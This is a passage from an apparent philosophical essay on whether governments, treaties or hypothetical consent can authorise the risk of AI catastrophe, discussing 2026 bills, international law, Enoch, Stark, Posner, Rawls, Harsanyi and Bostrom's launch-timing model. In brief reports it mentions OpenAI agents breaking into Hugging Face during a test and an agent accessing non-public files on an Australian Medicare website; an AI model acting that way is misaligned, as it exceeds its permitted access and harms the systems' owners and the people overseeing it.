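Even if an elected government has the authority to accept this risk for its citizens, it would still have to use it, by considering the danger of catastrophe and concluding that people should bear it. By early December 2026 no government had clearly done so, though President Donald Trump had come closest.

On 29 September Trump and the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord at the White House. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised, among other things, to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. The Townhall opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) defends the accord as better than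 years of rulemaking by slow agencies. That may be true, but Congress did not vote on the accord, and the companies' promises to be careful do not amount to public consent to the remaining risk.

Trump's refusal to slow development is more like a decision. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he told Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" the technology. *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*, an article in Mexico's Excélsior, reports that he had already signed an order in December 2025 that limits US states' power to regulate AI and sets up a task force to challenge their laws. But five months before the order, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws for ten years.

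An elected president has therefore chosen to let development continue. But in the same November speech, he called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people must manage carefully. If a ship's captain tells his passengers that the ice ahead is harmless, he hasn't asked them to accept the risk of sinking, and they don't accept it by trusting him. Trump seems to have decided that the danger is manageable, not that Americans should bear a substantial chance of extinction.

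Some bills before Congress would have the government refuse the risk. The best known is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The newspaper gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Sanders returned to the Senate floor on 2 December to demand the pause and the ban again.

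Congress has not passed the bill, but that doesn't mean it decided to permit what the bill would forbid. Legislators may prefer a different bill, expect a veto or run out of time. The US Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990) that judges can usually infer little from congressional inaction, because several explanations fit it equally well.

The fact that a technology is legal does not show that anyone weighed its danger. Legislators who leave the law alone may know that people in a free country can do whatever it does not forbid, but the same rule lets people sell inventions that no legislator has ever heard of. Inaction becomes more like a decision as legislators learn more. If the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, debated a ban, heard the experts' estimates and voted the ban down, it would be hard to deny that Congress had chosen to let people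 bear the risk.

Congress could also accept some of the risk by passing a law meant to reduce it. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require audits and incident reports and let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Passing it in this form would imply that companies may keep developing a model whose risk is catastrophic but not imminent.

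A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain serious incidents. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

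In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as AI able to seriously damage national security by displacing or subverting human authorities. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said a ban was not the right approach. Bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's help.

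We cannot conclude that the British government has accepted the risk. On 30 November Burnham said that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he adds that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Rejecting one measure against a risk does not amount to accepting the risk. But Burnham has not stopped anyone from developing the systems he warns about.

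The European Union has done the most in law. Under its AI Act, companies that offer Europeans the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, and it can order them to withdraw a model from the European market. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) objects that the Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. The Act's preamble mentions problems in controlling AI systems, but legislators set no level of extinction risk that Europeans should tolerate. By allowing models on conditions, the EU may have accepted whatever danger those models still pose, much as it accepts the danger of cars that meet its safety standards, but it has not accepted the danger from a model that a company is still testing in California.

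### Eight billion people without a vote

An American referendum would leave out most of the people at risk from AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, but only about 342 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, or 4.1%, live in the United States. Children and non-citizens cannot vote there, which leaves roughly 245 million eligible voters, just under 3% of the world's population. The other 97% or so, more than eight billion people, have no vote in the country where the leading companies are based. Including British voters, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, raises the share with a vote only to about 3.5%. China also has strong AI companies, but its citizens do not choose their national government in competitive elections.

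Voting alone can't settle who is entitled to a say, because someone first has to decide who may take part in that vote. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. In 1973, for example, the British government asked the people of Northern Ireland whether they wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Nearly everyone who voted said yes, but most Irish nationalists boycotted the poll, and many thought the whole island should have decided. A vote of the whole island might well have gone the other way.

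One answer is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that we cannot restrict the vote to the people actually affected, because we do not know who they are until the decision is made. If a town votes on whether to dam a river, the farmers downstream will lose their water only if the vote passes. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

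Goodin saw that this is impractical and considered whether states could instead limit what they do to outsiders or compensate those they harm. No state could compensate anyone for extinction, so only limits would help in the case of AI.

Robert Nozick had a different objection to the principle. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will deeply affect all four, but none of them should get a vote on whom she marries, so being affected is not enough to earn a say. However, none of the suitors has a claim to marry her, whereas everyone has a claim to their own life. A narrower version of the principle, which gives people a say only when a decision threatens something they have a claim to, would exclude the suitors and still include everyone whom AI endangers.

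The main rival view is that only people subject to a state's laws are entitled to a vote, because the state can force them to obey. This view explains why Canadians have no vote on American interest rates, even though these affect their mortgages. It also implies that a farmer in India has no right to vote on American AI policy, since he is not subject to American law.

This principle seems better for defenders of AI development, but it does not help them claim that the farmer has accepted the risk. If American elections have authority only over people subject to American law, they have no authority over him. So under either principle, Americans could not accept the danger on his behalf by voting.

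Christiano's theory suggests a third approach. He thinks people should have an equal say over matters in which they have roughly equal stakes, and he has doubted that the world as a whole meets this condition, because most political decisions matter far more to some countries than to others. But extinction would kill an Indian farmer and an American senator alike, so the case for a global vote is stronger on extinction risk than on trade or taxes.

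A global vote would be extremely hard to hold fairly, since many people live under governments that punish dissent. Even a fair vote would, like any election, bind people who voted no and so did not consent.

### What states owe one another

International law may still protect foreigners, even if they cannot vote. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. A tribunal held Canada responsible and declared in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. The International Court of Justice has since recognised that states have a more general duty to make sure activities under their control respect the environment of other states.

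The Trail tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody can supply for a catastrophe that has not happened. Later rules are better suited to risks. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. They apply to activities that will probably cause significant harm and to those with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. Under the articles, a state must assess the danger, consult the countries at risk, inform the people likely to be affected, and find out their views. But the articles have never become a treaty, and they cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences. Harm from a virus designed with AI would presumably count, but harm from a cyberattack is a less clear case.

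AI agents have already caused trouble across borders. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website for Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme, and gained access to non-public files. Australia's prime minister called the breach "obviously unacceptable".

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It holds that when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm, governments should not put off preventive measures just because the science is uncertain. They also rely on the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well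 as not to kill them. They conclude that since experts cannot rule out extinction, states must act to reduce the danger even though nobody knows how large it is.

The argument fits AI well in one respect, because it does not require an agreed probability of disaster. But lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, as the paper acknowledges. Precaution may also support developing advanced AI as well as restricting it, if the technology could prevent other disasters, such as pandemics. The United States has long denied that its main human rights treaty obligations protect people outside its territory, where nearly everyone at risk lives.

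Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, they describe only a duty to take care. A state could meet this duty by regulating its companies strictly and consulting its neighbours, and still allow some remaining danger that those neighbours had opposed. The Commission's articles require consultation but give the other countries no veto. International law might therefore forbid reckless AI development without requiring anyone's consent to the risk that remains.

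### Could a treaty supply the authorisation?

States can consent to things on their own behalf. If a government invites foreign troops onto its territory, for instance, their presence does not violate the state's rights. If nearly every state signed a treaty on how companies may develop AI, the developers would have a form of consent they now lack. The treaty would carry more weight if the states had negotiated on fair terms and represented their people, but many would not meet both conditions. A dictator's signature is little evidence that his subjects consent, and a poor country may sign because it needs a loan.

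The most detailed proposals aim to stop superintelligence rather than get people's permission for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which could add members later. Few parties would have a say in changing the terms, so that the council could respond quickly.

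This may be sensible for a treaty meant to keep everyone safe, but it makes the treaty a poor way to authorise risk. If the two powers later raised the limits, most countries at risk would have no say in the decision. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, proposes a coalition of strong countries in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and his plan has the same weakness.

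Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and the actual negotiations are much narrower. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China agreed in September to begin formal talks on AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The November agreement could prevent some disasters, but it does not address the risk from companies. Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

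The United Nations includes nearly every country, and its Secretary-General, António Guterres, has said that a few countries cannot decide the future of AI. But its General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and most of its resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Global News reports that Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI".

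In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed under UN supervision. The islanders petitioned the UN to have the tests stopped. The UN's Trusteeship Council urged the Americans to take precautions but did not tell them to stop, and the tests went on until 1958. Whatever authority the Council's decision had, the islanders had refused to accept the risk.

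## Can agreement that was never given justify anything?

Unlike the Marshall Islanders, who told the United Nations what they thought of the bomb tests, an unconscious patient can't say whether she accepts a blood transfusion. Almost everyone believes that doctors may give her one if she will die without it, and the natural explanation is that she would consent if she were awake. If this is why the transfusion is permissible, then hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent, and a defender of AI development might hope to justify the risk of catastrophe in the same way.

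The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to such arguments in the 1970s, when he criticised John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) gives the example of a man who weeds a woman's garden without asking and then demands $25, on the ground that she would have agreed to pay it. Even if he is right, she doesn't owe him the money.

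In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) explains why this objection is so persuasive. Consent is a power that has no effect until someone uses it, just as a runner who would have won a race she never entered does not get the medal.

Dworkin also thought that the imagined agreement was superfluous. There must be some reason why a person would agree, and that reason may justify what we do to her without any mention of agreement. Enoch sets out this objection in five steps. For the transfusion, they are:

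1. Doctors may give the transfusion because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So doctors may give the transfusion because of her wish to go on living.
5. So the fact that she would consent does nothing to justify it.

Enoch calls this the transitivity argument, after the principle in step 3. To reject step 2, we would have to say the patient would consent for no reason. This is hard to believe, since we ask what she would want if she were awake precisely because awake people can respond to reasons.

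Step 3 is more doubtful, since "because" can mean different things. Suppose the patient would accept blood only because an astrologer had told her to. The astrologer's advice would explain her consent but would not justify the transfusion. Enoch therefore concentrates on cases where people would consent for good reasons. A rational citizen, for example, would supposedly consent to having a government because life without one would be violent and chaotic. But avoiding that violence and chaos already seems to justify having a government.

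### The doctor need not know why

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares hypothetical consent with solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but the best explanation of how a nutrient gets into a plant may be that it dissolves, whichever structure is responsible.

Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, feels she owes it to her family, wants to finish a philosophy paper, or simply does whatever doctors recommend. Her doctor only needs to know that she would consent, just as he accepts a conscious patient's signature without asking her to defend her reasons.

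This reply works better for some kinds of hypothetical consent than for others. We can often say what a person would want if she were awake without judging whether her reasons are good. But Enoch suspects that a claim about what people would consent to if they were rational is already a claim about the reasons for consenting. A developer who says that rational people would accept AI risk is probably making this kind of claim. Unless he means only that accepting the risk would serve the aims people already have, he must show that it is worth taking, and their hypothetical consent then adds nothing to the justification.

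### Needles, faith and salt

Enoch still has to explain why hypothetical consent would ever matter. It doesn't help a thirsty woman that her glass might have had water in it, because she wanted the water to quench her thirst. Whether hypothetical consent is equally useless depends on why we want actual consent. To find out, Enoch compares several patients who need blood.

Enoch considers three unconscious patients who need a transfusion. The first would gladly have accepted it. The second is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in Enoch's example, forbids it. The third would have refused because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors are permitted to treat the willing patient and the man who fears needles, but he is unsure about the Christian Scientist.

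The Christian Scientist and the frightened man would both have refused blood if awake, and we can suppose that both would have accepted it if rational, so neither hypothetical answer explains the difference between their cases. Enoch, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, explains it by saying that the Christian Scientist's refusal is part of who she is. She wants to refuse blood and also wants to be the kind of person who refuses it, whereas the man may regard his fear as a nuisance and wish he could get rid of it. Giving her blood would attack her very self, while giving it to him would go against something he happened to want.

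One reason to want consent is what Enoch calls non-alienation, which requires us to treat people in line with their own deep commitments. When that is the reason, he thinks it can sometimes be enough to know what a person would have agreed to.

It can be hard to know what non-alienation requires. Suppose an unconscious patient is a devout Christian Scientist, but would have lost his nerve and begged for a blood transfusion if he had woken to find himself dying. Enoch is unsure whether doctors should follow the patient's faith or the consent he would have given. He suspects that both matter, since the case seems different from that of a believer who would still have refused and from that of a patient with no such beliefs.

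In his other main example, Enoch asks for the salt at a family dinner, and his daughter, who worries about his health, won't pass it. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and he understands her concern. But he insists that it is his body and his life, and if she still refuses, he thinks she fails to respect his autonomy. Enoch calls this second value sovereignty, meaning the final say over a matter that is one's own to decide. His daughter cannot justify her refusal by saying that he would give up salt if he were more sensible, because she has to respect the decision he actually made.

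An unconscious patient cannot exercise sovereignty in this way, so treating the man who fears needles becomes much easier to justify once he has fainted. The main objection to treating him was his refusal, and he is no longer refusing. The Christian Scientist's commitments, however, remain just as important when she is unconscious.

Enoch thinks people care about both values in politics, but he is especially confident that they care about who gets to decide. He imagines a political impasse in which one side forces its policy on the other and defends this by saying that the policy fits the other side's deeper commitments. He finds this defence "entirely ludicrous", and concludes that hypothetical consent cannot give anyone political authority, even a dictator whose policies suit everyone's deepest commitments. He does concede that suiting everyone's commitments would count in a political arrangement's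 favour.

Having to share the power to make political decisions doesn't entitle some people to replace the others' votes with a guess about how they would have voted. This is a reply to the possible objection that nobody has sovereignty over politics the way Enoch has it over his dinner, since people who disagree often need a common policy.

### Justifying a rule without binding anyone

The philosopher Cynthia Stark defends a limited role for hypothetical consent. She agrees that the gardener cannot collect his $25, and that imagined consent does not entitle a state to use force. But she distinguishes whether a political principle is justified from whether a particular person must obey it. An American can think that Canada has a legitimate government without being bound by its laws at home. Stark argues that hypothetical agreement among suitably idealised people can justify a principle, but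 that the duty to obey it must come from something else. Rawls, for example, thought that people have a natural duty to support just institutions.

Stark also denies that the imagined agreement is superfluous. A theorist can say that a principle is just because idealised people would choose it, much as the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins. The argument then depends on their imagined choice. The choice would be superfluous if they made it because the principle was already just, since it would then be only a sign of the principle's justice.

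However, this theorist still has to defend his description of the people choosing and of what they know. People who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that description too. According to *Risk Ethics*, none of the ideal situations philosophers have constructed seems to have made judgements about risk easier or less dependent on controversial values.

Some defenders of hypothetical consent have gone further than Stark. Nobody chooses the political system they are born under, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that we come closest to making it voluntary by showing that everyone has sufficient reason to accept it. Stark thinks this is misleading. If doctors operate on a patient against her will, the operation is not voluntary, even if she had every reason to have it.

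Imagined agreement has a more modest use as evidence of what is right. Enoch compares it with asking "What would Jesus do?", which can help a Christian find out what is right even if she doesn't think Jesus's doing something makes it right. Dworkin also saw a point in talking this way, since when we say that anyone would have agreed to a solution, we may mean that it is so obviously fair that only someone with a contrary interest could reject it.

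Hypothetical consent is useful evidence of fairness only when we can tell what people would agree to more easily than we can tell what is fair. We can easily guess that a passenger asleep on a train would want someone to wake her at the last stop. Whether she would accept the risks of AI is much harder to guess, because her answer would presumably depend on how likely a catastrophe is, and even experts disagree about that.

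### Refusals that do not count

We think consent can be void, for example when someone gives it at gunpoint, and in *Democratic Authority* (2008) the philosopher David Estlund asks why a refusal cannot be void too. As Frank explains in *Against Normative Consent*, Estlund holds that if it is wrong for a person to refuse, her refusal has no effect, and morally she is in the same position as if she had consented. Estlund calls this normative consent. Suppose an injured man urgently needs to get to hospital and his neighbour won't lend her car. If she ought to consent, Estlund's theory implies that we may treat her as though she had.

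This could solve the problem of paralysis. If a man is wrong to forbid everyone else to drive because their driving poses a one-in-a-billion risk to him, others can disregard his refusal without pretending he agreed.

Frank argues that normative consent faces a dilemma. Sometimes a person already has a duty to do exactly what she would be consenting to. For instance, everyone has a duty not to kill other people for pleasure, so requiring their consent to that duty is pointless. In other cases the duty is less specific, and the person can choose how to fulfil it. If a man has agreed to lend each neighbour one garden tool a month, he ought to lend something, but a neighbour can't take the hedge trimmer without his permission.

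Frank's argument is about the duty to obey the law, but a developer would face the same dilemma if he claimed that it is wrong to refuse AI risk because AI could cure fatal diseases. If people already have a duty to bear this risk, their consent doesn't matter, and the developer should explain why they have that duty. If they have only a general duty to help the sick, they might prefer to fulfil it by paying for ordinary medical research.

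It is also hard to believe that a mother does anything wrong by refusing to let a company take a 10% chance of killing her children. If the chance were one in a billion and the cures were certain, her refusal would be much more like that of the man who forbids driving. So to decide which refusals are void, we would need to know how dangerous AI is and how much good it would do.

### Paid in advance

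Economists and lawyers have used imagined agreement to justify risks more directly. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (1980), the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that people consent to efficient legal rules because the rules compensate them in advance. He began with a lottery, arguing that someone who buys a ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided that nobody deceived or forced her, because she also had a chance to win.

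Posner applied the same reasoning to accident law. Suppose a rule saves every driver $100 a year in insurance but denies a driver damages if a careful motorist hits her. In his view, the savings have compensated her in advance. She never agreed to the rule, but she would have if it had been practical to ask her.

If Posner is right, it may matter less that nobody could pay compensation after an extinction, because developers could compensate people beforehand, perhaps through cheaper goods and better medicine.

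Dworkin replied that Posner had shown at most that a rule was in people's interest. It may be in a woman's interest to sell her house, but a buyer can't move in until she agrees. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman objected that compensation is not consent either. Someone who takes a car and leaves its full price on the drive has compensated the owner but still taken the car without permission. Coleman wrote in 1988 that classical liberals could never accept that a person respects someone's rights merely by paying for what he takes. *Consent*, a book chapter that criticises Posner's theory, opens with this passage.

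The size of the payment would also be a problem. US transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million, a figure based largely on the extra pay for dangerous jobs. At $13 million, an American would need $13,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death and $1.3 million for a 10% chance. Paying $1.3 million to each of the 342 million Americans would cost about $445 trillion, more than ten times what the US economy produces in a year. Even this is probably too little, since people usually want disproportionately more for large risks. Developers could fairly deduct the value of the lives AI might save, which would be large by the same measure.

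The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that accident rules based on such calculations compensate people too little for some risks of death they did not consent to. He holds that their safety should count for more than the ordinary economic interests of those who endanger them.

Leonard and Zeckhauser (1986), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Applied to Risks*, defended cost-benefit analysis by appealing to what people would agree to. In this method, analysts put a money value on a project's expected benefits and harms, including deaths, and approve it if the total benefits exceed the total harms. A project can pass even if some people lose by it, so it may seem surprising that everyone would agree to the method.

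One reason they might agree is that losses can even out over time. Suppose ten towns face ten projects, each of which costs a different town $5 million and gives each of the other nine $1 million. Every town would object to the project that harms it, but over all ten projects each would gain $9 million and lose $5 million. If the towns had to choose a general rule in advance, they would all do better by approving every project with a net gain than by giving each town a veto.

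The argument that losses even out over many projects would not work if the same town lost every time. *Risk Ethics* distinguishes between the view that a risk to one person is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to anyone and the view that the benefit must go to that person. Analysts who simply add up costs and benefits rely on the first view, but people have little reason to agree to a method unless they expect to gain from it themselves. Losses also could not even out after an extinction, because there would be no later projects to make up for it.

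The philosopher Douglas MacLean, who edited the book containing Leonard and Zeckhauser's essay, doubted that hypothetical consent could justify such decisions. He argued that the further we move from what people actually agree to, the less their consent helps justify a decision and the more we have to show that the decision is rational. A defender of cost-benefit analysis can still try to show that a decision is rational, but can't claim that people chose it.

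### People who are awake

Infants and people in comas cannot say whether they accept the risk of an AI catastrophe. Most other people could answer if somebody asked them, and some have already refused, including many of those who signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

Suppose a surgeon knows that an unconscious patient will wake within the hour and can safely wait. He may be confident that she would agree to the operation, but he should still wait and ask. If she wakes and refuses, he can't justify operating by saying that he expected her to agree. AI developers could also wait for an answer, although the delay would harm some people, including those with diseases that AI might cure.

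A defender of AI development could try to use one of Enoch's other examples. A man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unstable. The only person nearby doesn't speak his language, and an interpreter will take some time to arrive. It may be permissible to hold the man back even though he resists, because he would change his plans if he knew about the danger. Perhaps people who refuse AI risk are like him, and would accept it if they knew how much good AI could do.

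But the interpreter will soon arrive, and the man can then decide for himself. There is no similar reason to avoid asking people about AI, since governments have had years to explain it to them. The man is also held back for his own safety, whereas AI developers would be putting people in danger. And anyone who inspected the bridge would presumably agree that it was unstable, while AI experts still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

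Non-alienation is still relevant to people who are awake. A permanent ban on advanced AI might go against the deepest commitments of a scientist who has devoted her life to ending ageing. A father who cares above all about his children's survival might feel the same about a decision to gamble with their lives. Governments have to choose one policy for both of them, and may be unable to satisfy both. If a policy did suit nearly everyone's commitments, that would count in its favour. Enoch also points out that hypothetical consent might make an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible. Developers might therefore wrong people less if they knew that most would welcome the gamble than if they knew that most would be horrified by it.

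Hypothetical consent is less helpful for babies than for unconscious adults, because babies have no deep commitments yet. Saying that a baby would accept the risk amounts to saying that taking it would be good for her. Parents and governments should consider what would be good for her, but they gain nothing by calling it consent.

Stark's approach could help governments choose safety rules, such as how much testing a company must do before it trains a more powerful model. If people with very different interests would all accept a rule under fair conditions, governments have a reason to adopt it. They would still need another justification for imposing the remaining risk on people who object. Imagined agreement may be more useful for finding fault with a plan than for approving it. If a developer cannot describe any fair conditions under which the people he endangers would agree to his plan,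 he has good reason to think the plan is unfair to them.

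## What would people choose if they did not know who they would be?

The veil of ignorance is the best-known way to describe fair conditions for an agreement. In this thought experiment, people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it. A landlord may favour rules that suit landlords, but if he might turn out to be a tenant, he has to care about tenants too. When deciding whether companies may build advanced AI, people behind the veil would not know whether they will be the founder of such a company, a patient waiting for a cure or a farmer who has never used a computer. Their choice might show whether the risk is fair, though it would not be anyone's actual consent.

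What they would choose depends on how much the veil hides. The economist John Harsanyi, who proposed his version in the 1950s, asked each chooser to suppose that she has the same chance of being anyone. In a society of *n* people, she has a 1 in *n* chance of living each person's life, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Harsanyi also assumed that a rational person who faces a risk maximises expected utility, which means that she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the people in a society have utilities *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on up to *U*ₙ, her expected utility is

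(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*.

This is the average utility of the society's members, so Harsanyi concluded that an impartial person would choose the society with the highest average. If she doesn't know how a policy will turn out, she works out the average for each possible result and weights it by that result's probability. She would therefore accept some chance of a catastrophe if the benefits were large enough.

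John Rawls hid more from his choosers in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They don't know how likely they are to be rich or poor, and Rawls thought they would have no good reason to assume equal chances. He argued that they would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose half the people in one country earn $20,000 and half earn $30,000, while in another half earn $10,000 and half earn $100,000. Rawls's choosers would pick the first country because its poorer half earns more. Harsanyi's would pick the second, unless the first few thousand dollars mattered far more to them than the rest.

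### When should people plan for the worst?

Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live by maximin. A woman who followed it could never cross a road, because a car might hit her, or drive over a bridge, because it might collapse. Rawls, however, had already said that maximin is usually a poor guide to uncertain choices. He defended it only for choices that meet three conditions:

- the choosers have no reliable way of telling how likely the outcomes are;
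- they care very little about anything they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin secures for them;
- the options they reject could turn out in ways they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought that the choice of basic principles of justice meets all three. His own principles would secure everyone's liberties and a decent standard of living, whereas a society that maximised the average might take away some people's liberty for the benefit of others. Crossing the road does not meet all three, because the woman knows that an accident is very unlikely, and if she never went out, she would lose her job and most of her friends, which matter a great deal to her.

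Rawls did not propose maximin as a rule for particular policies, but the philosopher Stephen Gardiner extended it to catastrophes in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He argued that planning for the worst is reasonable when Rawls's conditions hold and the feared outcomes are realistic. These limits were his answer to critics who often complain that precaution would forbid almost everything, since almost anything could end in disaster. Under the realism requirement, for example, a far-fetched fear about a new vaccine is not a reason to block it. Gardiner thought a good case could be made that climate change meets these requirements.

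AI meets the condition about probabilities better than most technologies do, since experts' estimates vary enormously and there is no accident record to correct them. The median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey also suggests that the threat is realistic in Gardiner's sense. Harsanyi would deny that this justifies maximin, because he thought a rational person should act on her best estimate, however rough. He has a point, since a rough estimate is still evidence. If nearly every expert put the risk at one in a billion, it would be odd to ignore them just because nobody had measured it.

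People could hardly accept extinction, but maximin helps only if they can avoid it by choosing differently. Even without advanced AI, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone. If so, the worst outcome is equally bad whether or not companies build advanced AI, and maximin gives people no reason to prefer either option. To choose between them, people would have to ask which option makes extinction more likely, and so rely on the probabilities that Rawls's choosers are supposed to lack.

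The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy 30-year-old in Norway might care little about becoming richer if she can keep what she has. A man dying of motor neurone disease has no satisfactory minimum to protect, and AI might save his life. Unlike precaution about climate change, which mostly costs money, precaution about AI might deprive some people of a cure.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

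Some opponents of AI development compare it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Someone who refuses Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses a bypass will probably die of the disease. Similarly, without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

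His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives people an average of 40 more years without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and will therefore live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everybody dies immediately. Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

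(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, we would replace 1,400 with 60, and the limit would fall to 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

Harsanyi's chooser would make the same calculation if she valued every year of life equally and considered only people alive today. Bostrom deliberately limits his analysis to existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He has since told critics that he meant only that, given his assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, and that he was not calling a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model leaves out a great deal, including the option of waiting.

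His timing models add that option. Safety researchers reduce the risk by some fraction each year, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. According to Bostrom's formula, people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The table shows what follows if the risk starts at 50%.

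| Yearly reduction in risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

There is no point in waiting for safety work that achieves very little, and the wait can be short if the work achieves a lot. In the 10% case, people should launch when the risk reaches 19%. Another year's work would reduce the risk by nearly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year and miss the benefits.

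The 2.5% is too high. It comes from assuming that the chance of dying each year is the same at every age, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that figure in the formula, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%. After a long wait, this threshold would be slightly higher, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they grow older.

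In Bostrom's models, people who discount future years should wait longer to launch if the quality of life would stay the same, but should generally launch sooner if life after a successful launch would be much better than life today. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, such as pushing development into military projects. He does not claim that his models settle what governments should do.

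### Is a life 35 times as long 35 times as good?

The simple launch rule treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40 years. Few people value life this way. Bostrom himself points out that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. A woman with small children may care far more about the next 20 years than about any 20 years in the twenty-eighth century.

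We can represent her preferences with a utility function that flattens out as life gets longer, such as
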